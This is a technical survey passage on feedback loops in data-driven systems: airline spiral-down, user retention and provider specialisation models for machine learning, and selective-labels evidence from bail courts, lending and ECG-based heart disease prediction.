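In the normal case, *ρ* is less than one half when the low fare is more than half the high fare. The rule then sets the protection level somewhat below average demand, and the next average falls too. In the exponential case, the threshold is *ρ* = 0.632. The new level is the average multiplied by ln(*f*<sub>1</sub>/*f*<sub>2</sub>), which is less than 1 when the fares are close enough together. The same arithmetic gave the same threshold for the newspaper seller whose orders collapsed. Eijken notes that real low fares are often at least half the high fare. The normal model isn't realistic, since it allows negative protection levels, but airlines and researchers have used it many times.

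Eijken also simulated a less extreme market, with 100 seats and an average of 100 customers, half of them flexible. The fares were 1 and 0.7, and the airline recorded every customer. The average level started at the best value, about 58, and spiralled down under all three forecasting methods tested. Under the worst method, it reached zero in fewer than five flights, which cost the airline 7% of its revenue. The level fell much faster than in Kleywegt and colleagues' example, but the loss was much smaller than the 75% in the 60-seat example because many customers in this market never switch and a cheap ticket still brings in 70% of the high fare.

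A wrong model can also push forecasts up. Dar (2006), in *Modelling the Performance of Revenue Management Systems in Different Competitive Environments*, simulated airline networks whose fares had fewer conditions than before. Methods that forecast demand for each flight separately underestimated demand for expensive tickets and accepted too many cheap bookings. Methods that forecast demand for each complete journey, including connections, overestimated that demand and turned away too many cheap bookings.

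### Simulations and airline practice

Some practitioners knew about the spiral before the mathematical papers appeared. Kleywegt and colleagues credit a simulation that Boyd, Kambour and Tama presented at a conference in 2001. The problem was becoming more urgent because low-cost airlines were selling cheap tickets with few conditions and older airlines were copying them. Fiig, Isler and colleagues, who include researchers at Scandinavian Airlines and Swiss, write in *Optimization of mixed fare structures* that the assumption of separate demand for each fare went from "questionable yet tolerable" to almost completely invalid. They describe the same loop, in which lost high-fare bookings lower the forecasts and lower forecasts lead airlines to offer more cheap seats.

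They also show how much revenue an airline can lose when customers switch to lower fares, using six fares from $1,200 down to $200. Ignoring seat limits, an airline that offers all six earns $90,175 if fare conditions prevent switching, but only $28,000 if everyone buys the lowest fare available. In the second case, the airline earns the most, $46,100, by selling nothing below $600. Opening the $400 fare would bring in about 27 more customers, but the 77 already willing to pay $600 would each pay $200 less. An airline that assumes demand for each fare is separate would count the revenue from the extra customers but overlook this loss.

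Simulations with several fares suggest that the damage depends on how many conditions the tickets still carry. Belobaba (2006), in *Pricing Challenges*, simulated two airlines competing on one route with six fares. Protecting seats raised revenue by 8.2% over first-come, first-served sales when the cheap tickets carried all the usual conditions, but by only 0.1% when they carried none. In Dar's networks, the simpler fares kept some differences between the tickets. They cut total revenue by around 16%, but the gain from a similar method rose from 6% to about 19%. Seat protection can therefore still be worth having when its forecasts are too low.

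These simulations don't measure a spiral in any real airline's bookings. The nearest thing to field evidence is Belobaba's remark that many airlines were overriding their systems by hand.

### From airline seats to training effort

Some AI companies have a problem similar to the airline's. Suppose a company runs a free and a paid version of a chatbot on the same computers, and some users will subscribe only if they use up their free allowance. If the company forecasts paid demand from past subscriptions and gives the spare capacity to free users, fewer people will need to subscribe, and its next forecast will be lower.

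The comparison is less direct for the quality of an assistant. An assistant has no fixed stock of seats, so giving one person a good answer doesn't leave fewer for others. But its developer must divide limited training effort, such as data collection, expert labelling and testing, among different kinds of user.

| Airline | AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Seats on one flight | Training effort for one version |
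| Protection level | Effort set aside for one kind of use |
| Forecast of high-fare demand | Forecast of that use, based on past logs |
| Flexible customer | Person who switches to another kind of use if it works better |
| Next flight | Next version, after retraining |

Suppose an assistant works in English and Welsh. If it were equally good in both, 20% of its conversations would be in Welsh, but making it equally good would require spending 25% of the training effort on Welsh. If Welsh gets less than that, people switch to English in proportion. For example, with 20% of the effort, only four fifths of those conversations take place in Welsh. For each new version, the developer sets Welsh's share of the effort equal to its share of conversations with the last version.

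If Welsh starts with 25% of the effort, it makes up 20% of the conversations, so it gets 20% of the effort for the next version. Its share then falls to 16%, 12.8% and 10.2%, and keeps shrinking by a fifth with each version. No users have left and the developer has a complete log, but the log doesn't show which English conversations would have been in Welsh.

If Welsh needs only 10% of the effort to be as good as English, however, its share stays at 20% and would recover even after a bad version. In this example, the spiral occurs only if a group needs more than its proportional share of the effort. That may be common for small languages, where developers have less existing text to work with.

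Flexible users exist, such as the dialect speakers in Liang and Wassink's survey who changed how they talked to a speech recogniser. The assumption that developers divide their effort according to past use is less certain. A developer breaks the feedback loop by setting a minimum standard for every language, regardless of how much each has been used.

The comparison with airlines has other weaknesses. An empty seat is worthless after take-off, but a new version of an AI system usually keeps much of what the old one could do, and training in one language can improve another. Both effects would slow or stop a spiral. A developer also doesn't normally have two fares to put into Littlewood's rule, so the thresholds of one half and 1/*e* don't apply. But developers can still make the same mistake of treating use as fixed when it depends on what they chose to offer.

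The two cases also differ in who is harmed. An airline loses money when it spirals down, because its flexible customers get cheaper tickets, so it has a strong reason to investigate. If an assistant gets worse in Welsh, the harm falls on its Welsh speakers, and the company may lose nothing as long as they keep using it in English.

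## Mathematical models of users who leave or choose another provider

Some Welsh speakers who find an assistant poor in Welsh will stop using it or try a competitor's instead of switching to English. Hashimoto and colleagues gave the first full mathematical model of the feedback loop that such departures create, and most later models build on it.

### Who stays and who arrives

The model sorts users into groups and follows the expected number in each, *N*<sub>k</sub>, from one version of the system to the next:

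$$N_k(t+1) = N_k(t)\,\nu(R_k(t)) + b_k.$$

*R*<sub>k</sub> is the average error that group *k* gets from the current version. The function *ν* gives retention, the share of the group that stays, which falls as the error rises. The last term, *b*<sub>k</sub>, is the number of newcomers. As in the speech recogniser example, the developer minimises the average error across current users.

If a group's error stays the same, its size settles where departures equal arrivals, at *b*<sub>k</sub>/(1 − *ν*). With 1,000 newcomers a round, a group that keeps 90% of its members settles at 10,000, and one that keeps 50% settles at 2,000. A group never has fewer members than its latest batch of newcomers, but its share of all users can still shrink to almost nothing if another group keeps growing.

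### When a fair solution is unstable

Suppose the right answer is −1 for everyone in one group and +1 for everyone in another, but the model has to give everybody the same number, *θ*. The error is the squared distance from the right answer, and retention is exp(−error). The average error is lowest when *θ* is the average of the users' right answers. If the groups are equal in size, this average is 0, both groups have an error of 1, and 37% of each group stays. If equal numbers of newcomers then join each group, the groups remain equal, so this is a fair fixed point.

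If one group becomes slightly larger, the model moves towards it. That group's error then falls and more of its members stay, while the other group loses more members. Newcomers join both groups in equal numbers, which brings the group sizes closer together again. The fair solution is stable only if the newcomers have the stronger effect.

Hashimoto and colleagues turn this into a test. For *k* groups of equal size and equal error *R*, the fixed point is unstable if

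$$\rho > \frac{k\,(1 - \nu(R))}{|\nu'(R)|}.$$

The left side, *ρ*, measures how much one group loses when the model shifts to suit another. When the model has a single parameter, *ρ* is the sum of the squared slopes of the groups' error curves, divided by the curvature of the average error. The right side is larger when more users are newcomers (their share at the fixed point is 1 − *ν*) and smaller when retention is more sensitive to error.

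In the example the slopes are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so *ρ* = (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The threshold is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4. The fair solution is therefore unstable, and a small difference between the groups grows by about 10% a round. The table follows the example from a start of 180 users in one group and 140 in the other, with 100 newcomers to each group every round. (The figures are direct calculations from the update rule.)

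| Round | Users, larger group | Users, smaller group | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Average error, current users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 140 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 236 | 124 | 0.48 | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 439 | 109 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.64 |

By round 30, the smaller group makes up only about a tenth of users. It levels off at about 102 users, nearly all of them newcomers, while the larger group keeps growing. As with the speech recogniser, full-population risk rises while the average error for current users falls. If the two groups are equally common among the people the system could serve, full-population risk rises from 1.02 to 1.36 over the 20 rounds.

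If people react twice as strongly to errors, so that retention is exp(−2 × error), only 14% of each group stays at the fair solution. Most users are then newcomers, and a small difference between the groups shrinks by about a third each round. A product that slowly loses dissatisfied people can therefore be at more risk than one that loses nearly everybody, because slow loss lets past differences build up. Even with fast turnover, though, a group that starts far enough behind will dwindle.

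If error is measured as the distance from the right answer instead of the squared distance, no retention function can preserve the fair solution. The best single estimate is then the median, which moves to the larger group's answer as soon as that group has one more user than the other.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a system that sorts cases into two classes. Two groups began with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 newcomers each per round, and the fraction of a group's users who stayed equalled the system's accuracy for that group. One dividing line worked well for both groups, and the first version of the system found it. But chance differences in accuracy left one group slightly smaller, the next version fitted the other group a little better, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the smaller group. In most runs, accuracy for that group fell quickly after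 about round 300. Because 1,000 of its members still arrived every round, here too the collapse was in the group's share of users. The best line for one group is right only half the time for the other. Under the simulation's retention rule, that accuracy would leave the smaller group with about 2,000 users, while the larger one could have hundreds of thousands. With a different training method, distributionally robust optimisation, accuracy stayed at about 80% for both groups.

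### Fairness rules that equalise the wrong thing

Whether a developer can prevent all this by requiring equal treatment of the groups depends on what is made equal, according to *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* by Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019). The paper uses the same update rule for a decision-maker, such as a lender, who accepts everyone with a score above a threshold. The decision-maker knows each person's group and can set a different threshold for each group.

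Without a fairness rule, this model has no feedback loop as long as the groups' scores don't change, because the best threshold for one group doesn't depend on the size of the other. A fairness rule links the two thresholds. It may require the same threshold for both groups, the same acceptance rate, or the same rate of wrongly accepting unqualified people. The decision-maker then has to compromise, and the compromise that minimises total error favours the larger group.

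If people leave because of errors, this starts the familiar cycle. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a system that starts out nearly empty, once the groups' shares begin to move they keep moving in the same direction. In the long run, the ratio of the groups' sizes is

$$\frac{N_a}{N_b} = \frac{b_a}{b_b} \cdot \frac{1 - \nu_b}{1 - \nu_a},$$

where *ν*<sub>a</sub> and *ν*<sub>b</sub> are the final retention rates. If equal numbers arrive but one group keeps 90% of its members and the other 50%, the first ends up five times as large. In some of the simulations, a group became a small minority even though it had more newcomers than the other.

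A rule that gives both groups the same error rate avoids this if people leave because of errors, because retention is then equal and the groups' sizes stay in proportion to their arrivals. But if people leave because they were rejected, rightly or wrongly, equal error rates may not produce equal retention, and a rule that equalizes acceptance rates is needed instead. The decision-maker therefore has to know why people leave before choosing a rule.

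Without a fairness rule, each group already has the threshold that is best for it, so the only way to equalize error rates is to give the better-served group worse service. Equalizing them keeps both groups in the data but doesn't improve the service for either.

### Providers that specialise

People who leave one provider may go to another, which then gets their data. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which every user has a habitual provider. A user uses that provider with probability *τ* and otherwise picks the one with the lowest error for them. Only the chosen provider then adjusts its model to that user. The learning method comes from *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024), where users who didn't choose on quality chose at random.

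The main result is the overspecialisation theorem. For any *τ* of at least one half and any two levels of error, however far apart, there is a market in which a single model could keep full-population risk below the lower level, but learning is certain to leave some provider with a risk above the higher one.

The proof uses two providers and two groups. Each provider predicts a number *y* by multiplying a measurement *x* by a slope. Suppose the right slope is 9 for the 1% of people who habitually use provider A and −1 for the 99% who habitually use provider B. If *x*² averages 1 in each group, a provider's error for a group is the squared difference between its slope and the right one. Provider A learns from its own users, settles on a slope of 9 and has no error for them. Its error for everyone else is 100, so its full-population risk, the average error across both groups, is 99. The best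 single model would have a risk of 0.99.

Users who shop around could break up this specialisation only by crossing over, with A's shoppers going to B and B's to A. This can last only if A's model suits B's group better than B's own model does. If *τ* is above one half, A still gets most of its own group and only a minority of the other, so A's group makes up a larger share of A's data than of B's. B's shoppers then prefer B, and the crossing can't last. The specialised outcome is possible at any *τ*, but when *τ* is below one half, crossing can also sustain itself, and the result depends on where the models start.

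The crossed outcome shows a weakness in full-population risk as a measure. With *τ* = 0.3 and the same two groups, the providers end up with full-population risks of 0.99 and 1.01 (again by direct calculation), close to the best possible. But both have fitted their models almost entirely to the majority, and the 1% get an error of more than 95 from either provider. In the specialised outcome, provider A has a very high full-population risk, yet every user gets perfect predictions. A provider's full-population risk matters to people who might have to use it, for example because its competitor closed or their employer chose it. It is a poor guide to how well people are served when they can freely choose a provider that suits them.

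Narang and colleagues could not calculate the outcome in general for *τ* below one half, so they ran simulations with *τ* = 0.3 on three sets of real data:

- Census records of 38,221 people in Alabama, from which five providers predicted who had a job.
- Film ratings by 69,474 people, which five providers predicted.
- Up to 30,000 Amazon reviews in nine product categories, which nine providers classed as positive or negative.

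In all three, some providers ended up far worse on the whole population than a single model trained on everyone. In census markets that began with one good provider, the worst of the five was about 47% accurate, against 79% for the single model. For films, the worst provider's squared error was above 5.6, against about 2.95. Small neural networks showed the same pattern on the census data. Letting a weak provider train on its competitors' answers closed most of the gap.

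The experiments used real data but simulated the users' habits. For the census and film data, the simulation grouped similar people and gave each group its own habitual provider. For the reviews, it did the same by product category. This builds in some specialisation from the start. If habits were unrelated to people's needs, each provider would have a more varied set of users.

### When specialisation helps

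*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies much the same process but reaches a more optimistic conclusion, because it measures the total error that users experience. It proves that this total never rises, whether users move or providers retrain. When users move towards a provider with a lower error for them, their own error falls and nobody else's changes. When a provider retrains, it lowers the average error of its current users.

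In a simple market, adding a second provider can cut the average squared error to a quarter. Suppose people's right answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each provider gives the same answer to everyone it serves. A single provider does best by answering 1/2, with an average squared error of 1/12. Two providers can answer 1/4 and 3/4 and each serve the half of people nearest its answer, which lowers the average to 1/48.

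Dean and colleagues also find that, apart from fragile special cases, outcomes are stable only when each group uses a single provider. If identical providers share the users evenly, the slightest difference between them starts to separate the groups. In a simulation based on Californian census data, three providers predicted commuting times for six racial groups, and each group ended up with one provider. They point out that this sorting may be harmful in some settings even if it makes predictions more accurate.

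A falling total can also stop well short of the best outcome. Take three groups whose right answers are 0, 1 and 5, the first two with 45% of people each and the third with 10%. Two providers do best if one answers 0.5 and the other 5, for an average error of 0.225. But if one provider starts with the first group and the other with the remaining two, they settle at 0 and 1.73. No group gains by switching, and neither provider gains by changing its answer. The average error is then 1.31, almost six times as high, and the smallest group has an error of 10.7 instead of zero. (The groups are an instance of an example that Dean and colleagues use to show that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.)

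In another simulation with 50 groups, the number of providers rose from two to 50 as existing ones were split. Total error fell, but some groups' errors rose along the way.

The theorem can hold even when some people get no service. Dean and colleagues represent opting out as a "null" provider that never learns and has a fixed error. People move to it when that error is lower than the one they were getting, so each departure counts as an improvement, and the total error can keep falling while a whole group leaves. The same problem arises with a single provider. Competition solves it only if a real provider finds it worthwhile to serve the group or happens to start close enough to what the group needs.

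### People who stay but stop explaining

A company can lose information about unusual preferences without losing any users. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model people who use a generative AI system for a task they could also do themselves, such as writing an abstract. In the model, each person's preferred result is a point on a bell curve. They can accept the system's default output, put effort into explaining what they want, or do the work by hand, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

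The system combines a person's message, *s*, with the average preference in its training data, *μ*:

$$\text{output} = w\,s + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_U^2}.$$

Here *σ*<sub>A</sub>² is the variety of preferences in the training data and *σ*<sub>U</sub>² is the vagueness of the message. A more careful explanation gets more weight but takes more effort.

In Castro and colleagues' model, people with common tastes accept the default, those with less common tastes explain what they want, and those with the rarest tastes do the work themselves. In one setting, where explaining takes moderate effort, the 61% of people whose tastes are within 0.87 standard deviations of the average accept the default. The people whose work changes most have mild preferences that aren't quite worth the effort of explaining.

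If the developer trains the next version on these outputs, which are less varied than people's real preferences, *σ*<sub>A</sub>² falls and the same message carries less weight. For example, if the message and the training data were equally spread out, the message's weight drops from one half to one fifth when *σ*<sub>A</sub>² falls to a quarter of its original value. Some people then need to explain more to get what they want, and others give up and accept the default. In simulations where everyone uses the system, outputs become increasingly alike, apart from a brief recovery after the first round, when people put in extra effort, and variety can't return if it disappears completely.

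In Castro and colleagues' model, opting out has the opposite effect from the one in the speech recogniser example. They assume that the next version also learns from work people did by hand, as a language model might from text on the web. When the people with the rarest tastes give up on the system, their own work brings those tastes back into the training data. The system improves for them, they return, and the cycle can start again. Castro and colleagues prove that as long as working by hand takes a finite amount of effort, variety either stays above some minimum or keeps going up and down. A company that trains only on its own usage logs would not get this benefit.

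### What the models assume about leaving

The models disagree about what makes people leave and about whether anyone still learns from them afterwards.

| Model | Why people leave or switch | Who learns from them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Their group's average error | Nobody |
| Zhang and colleagues | Errors, or some other known effect of the decisions | Nobody |
| Dean and colleagues | Another provider has a lower error for them | The new provider |
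| Narang and colleagues | The same, but only when they don't follow habit | The new provider |
| Castro and colleagues | Explaining costs more than working by hand | The same developer, from their own work |

In the first model, people leave because of the same error that the developer minimises in training. Hashimoto and colleagues found a reason to doubt this assumption when they studied retention for an autocomplete tool. They had crowd workers retype tweets written in either African-American or Standard American English, then asked whether they would use such a tool for their own writing. They used about 1,000 responses to estimate retention for each dialect. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, although the training error gave slang no special weight. The estimates were also based on what people said they would do after typing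 somebody else's words, not on how many users actually left.

People in these models also don't learn from long experience. In the first model, the chance of leaving depends only on the current version of the system, so someone it has served badly for a year is no more likely to quit than someone who joined yesterday. In the model of Narang and colleagues, habits never change, so a provider keeps a fixed share of its habitual users' requests no matter how badly it serves them.

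The assumption about newcomers may matter most. The basic update rule adds the same number of them every round, whatever the product's reputation, and only this keeps a badly served group from disappearing. Zhang and colleagues allow a more general rule in which arrivals also depend on how the system treats people. If friends and relatives of disappointed users don't try the product, *b*<sub>k</sub> falls as the error rises, and a group can then vanish in number as well as in share.

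## Evidence from courts, lending and medicine

The models in the last three sections describe what could happen. Courts, lenders and hospitals have real records with a similar gap, because they learn an outcome only after somebody releases a defendant, grants a loan or orders a test. Researchers in these fields have sometimes found the missing outcomes, so they can say how misleading the remaining records were.

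### Selective labels

A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether the defendant, if released, would miss the trial or commit another crime. The court learns the outcome only for defendants who go free. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. In machine learning, a label is the outcome that a model should predict. Labels are selective if a decision-maker's choices determine which of them enter the data.

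Cash bail selects defendants in two steps. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how the judge sets an amount and the defendant then pays it or doesn't. The court's records therefore depend partly on which defendants have money.

Similarly, a lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants, and a hospital confirms some diseases only in patients whose doctors order a definitive test. Medical statisticians have known about the hospital's problem, called verification bias, for more than forty years. Suppose a cheap test catches 70 of 100 people with a disease and misses 30. Doctors send 90% of people who test positive for the definitive test, but only 10% of those who test negative. They confirm the disease in 63 of the people the cheap test caught and 3 of those it missed, so the cheap test appears to catch 95% of cases instead of 70%.

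Accuracy on the accepted cases can mislead when the decision-maker saw something that isn't in the data. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. In court, the judge notices that 50 of them have family there to support them, and releases only those 50. Five of the released defendants (10%) miss their trial. Of the 50 in jail, 25 would have missed theirs if released. A model trained on the court's records predicts a 10% risk for anyone with this file. That prediction is correct when tested on released defendants, but the risk for all 100 is 30%.

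The model has estimated

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X, \text{released}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad P(Y = 1 \mid X),$$

where *X* is the file and *Y* = 1 means a missed trial. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes these as answers to two different questions. They coincide if the judge relied only on the file, but otherwise they can differ by any amount.

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, once approved 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from these loans, which is rare because it includes people a lender would normally turn away. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 whom Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so choosing people by their recorded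 features was enough to make the accepted borrowers unrepresentative, even without a loan officer's private impressions.

Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender, which let them compare its test results with the true outcomes. When they tested its scoring model on previously accepted applicants, it looked as if about 1.4% of the loans it approved would go bad. When the model chose from a representative sample of applicants, about 21% of the loans it approved went bad.

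### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts offer a way round part of the problem, because some judges release more people than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their method contraction. It works like this:

1. Find judges who handle similar cases, ideally because the court assigns cases at random.
2. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. The court knows how all of them behaved.
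3. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk, and jail the riskiest on paper until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
4. Compare the number of bad outcomes among those still free with the stricter judge's number.

In this invented example, each judge has 1,000 cases.

| | Released | Missed trials | Missed trials per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 | 18.0 |
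| Strict judge | 700 | 112 | 11.2 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 700 | 80 | 8.0 |

The strict judge jails 200 more people than the lenient one and prevents 68 missed trials. The algorithm picks 200 people to jail from the 900 the lenient judge released, and court records show that 100 of them missed their trials. Because all 200 had been released, nobody has to guess how a jailed person would have behaved.

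Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this comparison on New York City bail records in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. They count missed court dates as crime. Both figures come from a simulation in which the model also releases people whom the judges had jailed, so they depend partly on estimated outcomes. The comparison with lenient judges doesn't need those estimates, and it also favoured the model. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

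The method depends on judges having comparable cases. If the lenient judge mostly sits on days with minor charges, the comparison is invalid. The method also assumes that a released defendant would behave the same whichever judge released them, which may be false if one judge orders drug testing or monitoring more often. Finally, the algorithm must be designed for the same goal as the judge's. If a judge accepts a higher risk of a missed court date so that a parent can stay with a child, that decision shouldn't be counted as a prediction error.

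Even when these conditions hold, contraction can evaluate only rules stricter than the most lenient judge. In the example, it can't estimate what would happen if the court released 950 people. It also keeps the lenient judge's 100 refusals, so it tests the algorithm as a second filter, not as a replacement for the judge.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects who goes free but is otherwise unrelated to how defendants would behave. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) develops related tools to measure whether a bail algorithm discriminates.

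A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a less favourable result than the New York simulation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on the arrestee's age and criminal history. The judge agreed with the recommendation 76% of the time when shown it and 70% when not, but the decisions made with it were no more accurate. Following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, largely because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

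The trial gets around the problem of selective labels by comparing cases with and without the recommendation. A judge can wrongly release someone, which the court sees, or wrongly demand bail, which it doesn't. The number of wrongful bail demands equals the number of people who would behave well if released, minus the number the judge released who did behave well. The first number is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same, on average, with and without the recommendation, so it cancels when the researchers compare the two groups.

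The two results are compatible because the New York study simulated a machine-learning model that replaced judges, while the Dane County trial measured whether a simple score helped a judge who was free to ignore it.

### What selective records can establish about accuracy and fairness

Most proposed algorithms have never made a real decision, and the records available to evaluate them cover only some of their disagreements with human decision-makers. D'Amour met this problem as a student consultant to a small-loans company, and describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025). When the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the repayment record showed which decision was right. There was no such record for loans that the algorithm would have granted but an officer had refused. If these unrecorded cases make up 15%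 of applications, they could make the algorithm's error rate up to 15 percentage points higher or lower than the officers'.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what can still be established from such records. They judge a rule by its error rate in each of two groups and by the gap between the groups in how often people get a given decision. Selective labels make the error rates uncertain, but the gap is still known exactly because it doesn't depend on outcomes. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one.

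Their test assumes that every missing outcome would have proved the current rule right. A refused applicant, for example, counts as someone who would have defaulted. If another rule still makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were. Liu and colleagues show how to construct such a rule and prove that no other rule can guarantee a larger improvement for both groups. But if the test finds no better rule, the records can't show whether the current one is among the best.

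To locate the frontier itself, Liu and colleagues have to assume that outcomes are missing at random and that the recorded ones have coverage. Even the benefit-of-the-doubt test requires some good and some bad recorded outcomes for every kind of person. A bank that refuses everybody below a fixed score can't meet this requirement, so the test is least useful where coverage is worst. They have not yet applied their methods to real records.

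### Heart attacks and ECGs

Selective labels can make a model look too accurate. They can also reverse its ranking, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They study acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The syndrome includes several kinds of heart attack, which often show on an electrocardiogram (ECG), and unstable angina, which may not. Doctors can confirm the details only by catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube to the heart's arteries.

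Suppose that 5% of patients with normal ECGs and 5% of those with abnormal ECGs have a form of the disease that is invisible on the ECG. Another 20% of those with abnormal ECGs have a visible form. Doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs. When the ECG is normal, they decide based on symptoms, and test half of the patients with the invisible form and 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, they test 25 who have the disease and 19 who don't.

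| Share with the disease | All patients | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 5% | 57% | 3% |
| Abnormal ECG | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A model that uses only ECGs and learns from tested patients will rate a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one. This is correct for tested patients, because a person with a normal ECG who gets a catheter usually had some other alarming sign. But the reverse is true for untested patients, among whom a hospital might want to use the model to find missed cases.

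Schubert and colleagues looked for this pattern in the records of an American emergency department. They trained three ECG models on patients who had catheterisation, to predict who would need a stent or bypass within ten days. Then they applied the models to 65,854 visits by patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Since nobody had diagnosed these patients, the researchers used major heart problems or death within 30 days as a stand-in for a diagnosis. They also trained models for particular diagnoses on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had their arteries examined, and applied them to the same American patients.

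The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient who had the outcome higher than a random patient who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model trained to predict | AUC, catheterised patients | AUC, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
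| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

A hospital that chose among the Chongqing models by testing them on catheterised patients would have picked the one for any acute coronary syndrome, which is almost useless for patients who were not catheterised. The unstable angina model is even worse for those patients, because the people it scored as lowest risk fared worse than those it scored as highest. Among the tenth with the lowest risk scores, 34.3% had a major heart problem or died within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest.

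The stand-in outcome is the main weakness, because some missed cases do no harm within 30 days and some patients have heart problems for other reasons. The two columns also measure different outcomes, so the drops from one to the other aren't due to selection alone. But all the models were evaluated on the same untested patients and the same outcome. The ones that failed were those whose targets included disease an ECG may not show, which fits the proposed mechanism well.

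### Retraining on accepted cases

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it approves, a problem known as selective labels. When it retrains its model on those loans, each version's approvals determine the next version's training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how badly this can go, even when the population never changes.

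Every applicant in the example would repay a loan. The lender knows one feature of each, *x*, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. Its model estimates the probability of repayment as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta x}}, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le B,$$

and it accepts anyone whose estimate is at least one half. The lender fits *θ* in the same way as a developer fits a reward model, by minimising the average of −log(estimated probability of what happened).

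If the lender had records for everybody, it would choose *θ* = 0. A higher value raises the estimate for the 10% but lowers it for the 90%, and the average loss increases with *θ* at a rate of 1/(1 + e<sup>−*θ*</sup>) − 0.1, which is positive throughout the range. At *θ* = 0, everyone has an estimate of one half and gets a loan.

Now suppose the lender starts with *θ* slightly above zero, say 0.001. The estimate for the 90% falls just below one half, so the lender refuses them all. It lends only to people with *x* = +1, and they all repay. On these records, a higher *θ* is always better, so the next version has *θ* = *B*, the largest value allowed. That version accepts the same people and produces the same kind of records, so the lender never changes *θ* again. The table shows the result for *B* = 5.

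| | *θ* = 0 | *θ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of repayment, *x* = −1 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Estimated chance of repayment, *x* = +1 | 50% | 99.3% |
| Applicants accepted | All | 10% |
| Average loss, accepted applicants | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Average loss, all applicants | 0.69 | 4.51 |

Both values of *θ* are fixed points, but the good one is unstable, because any move above zero leads to *B* in a single round. Since *B* can be any positive number, the result can be arbitrarily far from the correct answer. Keeping old records wouldn't help, because no version with *θ* above zero has accepted anyone from the larger group.

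However, the example depends on an unusually rigid model. The model has no constant term, so it can't raise its estimate for one group without lowering it for the other. An ordinary model could have predicted repayment for everyone.

Kozodoi and colleagues found a milder effect when they simulated a lender that retrained its model on all accepted applicants after each of 500 batches of applications. The model improved as the records accumulated, but it never caught up with one trained on all applicants, including those rejected. On average, the share of bad loans among those it approved was about six percentage points higher.

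### Rejected applicants and absent users

A lender knows whom it refused, but an AI provider may know much less about the people missing from its data. Monedo had 2,409 features on file for each of 18,047 rejected applications. In Valdrighi and colleagues' example, the lender could see that it was refusing 90% of applicants and that everyone it refused had *x* = −1.

| Person | What the organisation has | What it lacks |
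|---|---|---|
| Rejected loan applicant | The application | Whether they would have repaid |
| Untested patient | The ECG and later medical records | The diagnosis |
| Chatbot user who doesn't rate an answer | The conversation | Whether the answer helped |
| User who quit | Records of earlier use | What they have needed since |
| Person who never came | Nothing | Everything, including how many there are |

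The evidence from lending and medicine therefore carries over best to people who use a chatbot but don't rate it. Their conversations are like the ECGs of untested patients, and the provider can check how they differ from the rated ones. But a pattern in the rated conversations might not hold in the unrated ones if people decide whether to rate for reasons that the log doesn't contain. The provider has no conversations to compare for people who never used the chatbot. It also can't accept such people at random, as Monedo did, because they haven't applied.

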